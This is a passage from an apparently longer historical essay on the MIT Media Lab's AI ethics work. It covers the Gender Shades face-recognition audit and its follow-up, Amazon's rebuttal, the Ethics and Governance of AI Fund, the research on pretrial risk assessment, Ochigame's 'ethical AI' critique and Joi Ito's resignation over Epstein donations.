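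In 2017, Hal Abelson, a computer scientist on Buolamwini's thesis committee, asked her what harm it did if a computer got a politician's gender wrong. She was taken aback. As a child she had often been asked whether she was a boy or a girl, and she thought the insult was a harm in itself. But she took his advice to explain that engineers used similar techniques to identify suspects and detect skin cancer. On that argument, the audit was a warning that other systems might also fail, but someone would still have to test them.

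### The retest and Amazon

Buolamwini sent her findings to the companies before the paper came out, without telling them who their competitors were. IBM replied almost at once. Its engineers repeated the test on their own photographs, found even worse results for the old model and brought a new model to her office at the Media Lab. When she presented the paper in February 2018, she reported that IBM's accuracy on darker-skinned women had risen from 65.3 to 96.5 percent by the company's own count. That count was generous because IBM had set its product to accept only labels with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. The League's later test used every label the product gave, and IBM scored lower.

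Deborah Raji, an undergraduate intern, led a later test, which she and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They ran the same portraits through updated versions of the three products from the original audit, made by IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and through two others, from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The first three companies had all released updates within seven months of the original audit. Their products' overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon's product misclassified 8.66 percent of all faces and 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 6.60 and 22.50 percent, respectively.

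The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that naming companies in public made them fix their products. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving too. IBM provides better evidence because its engineers answered the audit directly and within weeks.

Amazon was already selling its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police departments, and it disputed the findings. A vice-president, Matt Wood, called the paper and a *New York Times* article about it "misleading". According to Buolamwini, he mainly argued that a test of gender classification did not apply to Rekognition's ability to recognise people. Company representatives had also said at the last minute that they had not seen the results, although she had records of sending them and had published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, the previous summer.

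Buolamwini answered in two long Medium posts, arguing that bias in one face-analysis task was a reason to worry about the others. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, organised a letter of support that 75 researchers signed. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon.

Wood was right that the tasks differ, but that was no reason to think Rekognition identified everyone equally well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such systems, published better evidence in December 2019. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In one-to-many searches, false matches were more common for African American women. Buolamwini felt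 vindicated, and her warning had been sound. Rekognition's accuracy remained unknown because Amazon had not submitted it to NIST.

### Effects on companies and law

Gender Shades helped a campaign that tenants of a Brooklyn housing complex had already organised themselves. Their landlord wanted to replace key fobs with face recognition in the complex, which had more than 700 flats. Most of the tenants were women, elderly people or people of colour. In April 2019 a lawyer for the tenants wrote to Buolamwini about the paper, and she agreed to write in their support. The landlord gave up the plan later that year. Buolamwini also testified to Congress in May 2019.

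Gender Shades probably influenced larger decisions, but it's hard to say how much. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. Civil-rights groups had already campaigned against police use for years, and Americans were protesting the murder of George Floyd. Microsoft's 2022 decision to retire its feature that guessed gender and age is closer to what the audit studied.

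Companies can also respond to a high error rate by collecting more faces. CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up, worked with Zimbabwe's government on a project that would give the company more images of darker-skinned people. In 2019 reporters found that a Google subcontractor had been gathering face scans from homeless people in Atlanta. Buolamwini wondered whether her work was contributing to the exploitation of people like her. She had wanted to stop harmful uses of face recognition, but a company could use her results to improve a surveillance product. Critics of the lab's wider work on AI ethics later made a similar point about research that helps firms avoid bans.

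The scores from 2017 and 2018 are now too old to describe the products on sale. NIST has continued to test face recognition, and by 2025 it was regularly publishing error rates by sex, age and region of birth. Many systems still produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. The Algorithmic Justice League has meanwhile expanded its work well beyond accuracy. It has published a proposal for a federal office that would regulate face recognition somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Buolamwini has also campaigned against face scans at American airports, and in 2023 she urged President Biden to stop them for domestic flights. In the Design Matters interview *Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, she pointed out that passengers have a right to refuse the scan but most do not know it, a problem of consent that greater accuracy would not solve.

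### What Ito contributed

Buolamwini conceived Gender Shades and did most of the work. Her master's thesis, *Gender shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), had already introduced the parliamentary portraits and the comparison of four subgroups. Gebru taught her much of the computer vision she needed and helped turn the thesis into the 2018 paper. Zuckerman offered her the research post and supervised the thesis.

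Ito does not appear in the credits. "Gender Shades" thanks only Raynham and lists no funder. The MIT Media Lab's press kit for the project names Buolamwini, Gebru, Raynham, Raji and Zuckerman. In the acknowledgements of her memoir, Buolamwini thanks the Media Lab for "the freedom to create on the edges", but does not mention its director.

There is also no sign that Ito raised money for the project. Zuckerman's group relied mainly on grants from foundations such as Ford, Knight and Robert Wood Johnson. During Buolamwini's first term, the group's finances were so uncertain that Zuckerman advised her to get to know other professors in case it closed. The Ford, MacArthur, Sloan and Rockefeller foundations later funded the League. But Buolamwini thought that the lab's way of funding research, and especially her place in Zuckerman's group, left her freer than most AI students to test big technology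 companies. Ito inherited that funding arrangement and deserves some credit for maintaining it.

Ito's clearest contribution was publicizing the finding. In April 2018, about six weeks after the paper appeared, he wrote an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (Ito, 2018) arguing that people other than engineers should help design extended intelligence. In support, he cited the finding of "my colleague Joy Buolamwini" and Rahwan's Moral Machine, but he did not mention Gebru or Zuckerman. He also used the result as an example of biased training data leading to biased output, a plausible explanation that the audit had not established. The essay brought the finding to readers concerned with civil liberties, though newspapers had already covered it.

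The lab's communications office promoted the study as well. But when Amazon attacked the follow-up in January 2019, while Ito was still director, Buolamwini asked colleagues at MIT to defend her in public and got little help. Zuckerman wrote a post supporting her, but others, whom she does not name, declined, mostly because they worried about funding or antagonising Amazon. She noticed that MIT and the Media Lab were raising money at the time, and felt that most of the university's leaders had abandoned her.

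## The $27 million fund, the charge of serving industry, and Ito's resignation

By the time of Buolamwini's dispute with Amazon, Ito had helped set up a fund meant to give researchers money of their own, so that companies would not dominate the study of AI's effects on society.

### Who paid and who decided

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund opened in January 2017 with $27 million. MIT News listed five donors: the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network (eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic firm), Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Jim Pallotta. The Miami Foundation, which administered the money, later hired consultants to evaluate the results. Their *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) counted only $26 million: $10 million each from Hoffman and Omidyar's philanthropy, $5 million from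 Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. It did not list Pallotta, which may explain the $1 million difference.

The fund was supposed to bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* argued that basing it at two universities would bring in voices that "industry-driven" efforts might leave out. But much of the money came from the technology industry, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board.

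The people who would receive most of the money also helped to run the fund. Its principals included Ito, another member of the Media Lab and two leaders of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, along with Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president. Ito was also on Knight's board. In October 2017 an 18-person steering committee with six voting members began to advise on grants. It hired a director, Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy work on AI. According to Etulain and colleagues, the selection process was meant to have a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formality. Outside the two universities, most grants went to organisations that the director or the universities already knew.

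By 2022 the fund had given about $23.3 million to 39 grantees. The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million and the Media Lab $6.2 million, together 62 percent of the total.

### What the lab did with its share

The Media Lab spent its money on research, software and teaching. One team built Gobo, which lets people adjust the algorithms that filter their social media. Another used machine learning to check whether women and men describe the chest pain of angina differently, and found no difference. The lab and the Berkman Klein Center also ran Assembly, a programme in which engineers from industry worked with academics on problems of ethics and governance.

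The fund clearly paid for one of the three projects that made the lab known for AI ethics. Etulain and colleagues listed the Moral Machine and Rahwan's group among the work the fund supported, though that work, like Breazeal's, began before the fund did.

Much less connects the fund with Breazeal. The evaluators named none of her group's projects, though she co-wrote *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 paper led by Rahwan that appears in their list of the fund's publications. Gender Shades is not on that list, but the list is only a sample. The fund did help turn a small workshop on fairness in machine learning into an independent conference, and Buolamwini presented Gender Shades at the conference's first meeting, in February 2018. She therefore benefited from the fund even if it never paid for her research.

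About a quarter of the fund's grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or business practice, though the evidence was largely their own accounts. Seven of the 39 reported nothing beyond papers and prototypes. Ito had promised "a dynamic network", but Etulain and colleagues concluded that the fund had not produced sustained collaboration even between its two main institutions.

### Ito changes his mind about bail

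The fund also paid for the research on pretrial risk assessment that Ito took part in. These assessments use past cases to score how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Many American reformers hoped the scores would replace cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor.

In June 2016 Ito wrote that it was "quite reasonable to assume" machines could make bail and parole decisions much more accurately than judges. At a meeting he attended, some participants proposed replacing judges for these decisions. A philosopher and several members of the clergy objected that having a human judge mattered more to society than getting the correct answer. Ito took this mainly as a problem of public acceptance, which society-in-the-loop might solve. He already knew that biased police records would produce biased predictions, but he still thought of the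 task as prediction.

By November 2017 Ito was more cautious. The Massachusetts Senate had passed a bill that would require courts to use a risk assessment tool before trial, and he and ten other researchers from MIT and Harvard responded with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice but asked for serious study first. They pointed out that many tools fail to distinguish someone who might miss a hearing because of mental illness from someone who might commit a violent crime. They also warned against buying secret software from private vendors, as many local governments had done with voting machines. According to Etulain and colleagues, who relied on the grantees' reports and an interview with Ito, the legislature changed the bill along the lines the researchers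 had recommended.

A few weeks later, Chelsea Barabas and Karthik Dinakar, two Media Lab researchers, made the more radical argument with Ito and two others in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017). The paper began with the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that ProPublica's journalists had accused of racial bias in 2016. The tool's critics wanted it to make the same kinds of mistakes equally often for every racial group, while its defenders said a given score should mean the same level of risk for everyone.

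The two demands usually conflict, though both sound fair. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of the people with a high score are later rearrested, as are 20 percent of those with a low score. The tool gives a high score to 50 of 100 people in the first group and to 25 of 100 in the second. In the first group, 60 people are never rearrested, and 20 of them (33 percent) had a high score. In the second, 70 people are never rearrested, and 10 of them (14 percent) had a high score. No tool can avoid this conflict unless both groups are rearrested at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

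Barabas and colleagues thought this debate missed the main question, which was what the scores were for. A judge can use a prediction to decide whom to lock up, but it is little help in working out what would make a person less likely to offend, because the factors that predict an arrest need not cause it. They gave the example of heavy policing, which leads to more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrest, but therapy that reduces resentment will not lower the number of arrests while the policing stays the same.

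They proposed using machine learning to find patterns that suggest a cause, and then testing whether the cause is real. The best test is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people at random to receive a service or not and compare the outcomes. Such experiments were rare in criminal justice. One survey the paper cited found that researchers had used them for only 16 percent of the programmes evaluated.

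This criticism of relying on scores is persuasive, but a judge deciding whether to release someone cannot wait for an experiment. A good prediction could also help a court decide who most needs a reminder or a lift. The paper reported no experiment, so it showed what the group wanted to study more than what would work.

Ito took the argument to a wider audience in *Wired*, writing in *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror* that society should use algorithms to examine itself rather than to predict what individuals will do. He now wanted people to "stop striving for 'unbiased' prediction". He worried that courts would replace cash bail with ankle bracelets and drug tests without knowing whether these helped, or whether a bracelet stopped someone from going to work. He also described a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania that learned from public-service records. Poor families use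 those services more, so their children looked more at risk.

His colleagues Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle went further in July 2019, when they published *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, a statement signed by 27 researchers, including Buolamwini. The signatories wrote that arrest records reflect how police treat different races as well as how people behave, and that technical fixes could not solve this problem. They recommended other reforms and sent the statement to a commission of the Illinois Supreme Court, among other bodies.

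Other experts disagreed. Garrett, Rudin and a co-author who had developed some of the tools defended them in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. On accuracy, though, later evidence went against Ito's early optimism. The policy brief *AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2020) concluded that AI was unlikely to predict missed hearings and new arrests much better than existing tools, because both depend so heavily on chance.

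### "Ethical AI" as a defence against law

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student, worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and left in August 2019. That December, The Intercept published Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), the most damaging criticism of the lab's AI ethics work.

The argument starts from three ways in which a government can treat a technology:

- *No binding law*: companies follow ethical principles if they choose.
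- *Moderate law*: companies must make technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, that do little harm to profits.
- *Restrictive law*: the government limits the technology or bans it.

Ochigame's next premise is that large technology companies accept voluntary principles and moderate law but oppose restrictive law. The example is face recognition, which San Francisco and three other cities had banned local government from using by 2019. Microsoft, meanwhile, was lobbying for a law in Washington state that would require tests for bias. A big company may prefer moderate law to none, because it can pay for such tests more easily than a small one can.

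The third premise is that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM all published principles or "fairness" tools in 2018, the same year the companies faced protests, some by their own staff, over military contracts, sales of face recognition to the police and the misuse of personal data. The principles and tools treated these problems as something engineers could correct.

Finally, Ochigame argued that universities made this view respectable. The companies often cited research that Ito's fund had supported. The fund, Google, Facebook and Microsoft all sponsored the same conference on fairness, and Ito regularly met technology executives. Ochigame concluded that "ethical AI" had become part of a lobbying strategy, whatever individual researchers intended.

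The main evidence was a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab had joined. California planned to abolish cash bail and rely more on risk scores. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on how the state should do this. The draft set out minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly, such as better data, training and review.

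Ochigame and three colleagues objected that this treated an unjust practice as a technical problem. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership, say so publicly and spend the money on groups doing more useful work. Ito partly agreed, but the lab stayed in the Partnership. He told David Siegel, a hedge-fund billionaire, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms that don't work well. In January 2019 he and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Ito said Suleyman had meant the group to be more substantive.

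### Does the charge hold?

Ochigame was there and quoted emails at length, which makes the account of the dispute hard to dismiss. The Intercept also had no obvious reason to be unfair to the fund, since Omidyar paid for both, as the article acknowledged. Still, the account relies on what one participant chose to include, and neither Ito nor Suleyman answered the publication's requests for comment.

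The record does not support the simple charge that companies bought the lab's opinions. A year before the dispute, Ito's name was on research that rejected the Partnership's approach. His fund also financed campaigns for restrictive laws. It gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which used the money to hire a policy lawyer and helped win eight local bans on government face surveillance. But advocacy groups received only about 5 percent of the fund's money, while academic institutions received 80 percent.

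California also fits poorly with the claim that companies were protecting their profits because, as Ochigame noted, none of the Partnership's major firms sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. It is plausible that the firms wanted to defend the general idea that better engineering makes a disputed technology acceptable, which would help them in the much larger market for face recognition, but the emails do not show this. In its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, the Partnership also conceded that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, though it said they might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically.

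Ochigame's case is stronger on Ito's own conduct. Ito made his sharpest complaints in private, to people whose support he wanted, and described Siegel as a "potential funder". Ochigame thought such friendly criticism could help open a business relationship. By staying in the Partnership, Ito also left the lab's name attached to an organisation whose advice he thought was too weak. Access Now, a digital rights group that had received money from the fund, quit the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not seen the organisation change the attitude of its member companies. Its departure suggests that leaving was a realistic choice.

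The broadest claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field, goes too far. Ochigame acknowledged that a few researchers had worked on fair algorithms before 2016. Breazeal and Buolamwini had also come to the subject through their own work with robots and cameras. Ochigame did not discuss them or the Moral Machine. The criticism applies better to how companies used such research.

The article drew few direct replies, and those were slight. The Canadian education writer Downes remarked that this sort of thing probably happens a lot, and not only in ethics. Scholars took up the wider argument. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection on AI ethics and industry, reprinted Ochigame's essay. *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022) discussed a paper by the media scholar Luke Munn, who had counted more than 80 sets of ethical principles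 for AI. Munn found most of them vague, and many had no means of enforcement.

### Epstein's money and the resignation

Ito had already left when Ochigame's article appeared. On 15 August 2019 he apologised for his ties to Jeffrey Epstein and admitted taking money from him for the Media Lab and for his own outside investment funds. He did not mention that Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida to a sex offence involving a minor before giving the money. The New Yorker then revealed, as The Intercept recounted, that Ito had taken many steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. Ito resigned from MIT the next day. He also gave up a visiting post at Harvard and his seats on the boards of the Knight Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the New York Times Company.

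Ethan Zuckerman, who had supervised Buolamwini's thesis, had announced in August that he would leave the lab. His group worked on social justice, and he felt he could not honestly continue that work at a lab that had taken Epstein's money and disguised the relationship. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, defended Ito, who was a friend. Lessig thought taking the money had been a mistake, but argued that keeping a gift anonymous at least stops a disgraced donor from using it to improve his reputation. However, secrecy also prevented people at the lab from objecting to a donor they did not know about.

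MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. The firm's January 2020 report found that Epstein had given the university $850,000, of which $525,000 went to the Media Lab after his conviction. Ito was not solely responsible for the secrecy, because three MIT vice-presidents had learned of the gifts and the conviction in 2013 and had allowed the lab to accept more as long as the sums were small and nobody publicised them.

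The $525,000 was less than a tenth of what the lab received from the AI ethics fund. Epstein was not among the fund's listed donors, and he does not appear in the published credits for the Moral Machine or Gender Shades. Funding for Breazeal's group is harder to trace because the group drew on the lab's common funds, but nothing in its published work on children and robots indicates that he supported it.

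The scandal changed how people wrote about the lab. In 2017 MIT News had presented it as a place where experts from every field would make AI "socially responsible", and a year earlier President Obama had called Ito an expert on the subject. The Intercept opened its article with the irony that a man at the centre of an ethical scandal had led academic work on ethics, and asked how someone with no formal training had come to be seen as an authority. In 2021 and 2022, Etulain and colleagues interviewed people who knew the fund's work. Some still considered MIT and Harvard leaders in AI ethics, while others doubted that the two universities had ever brought the field together.
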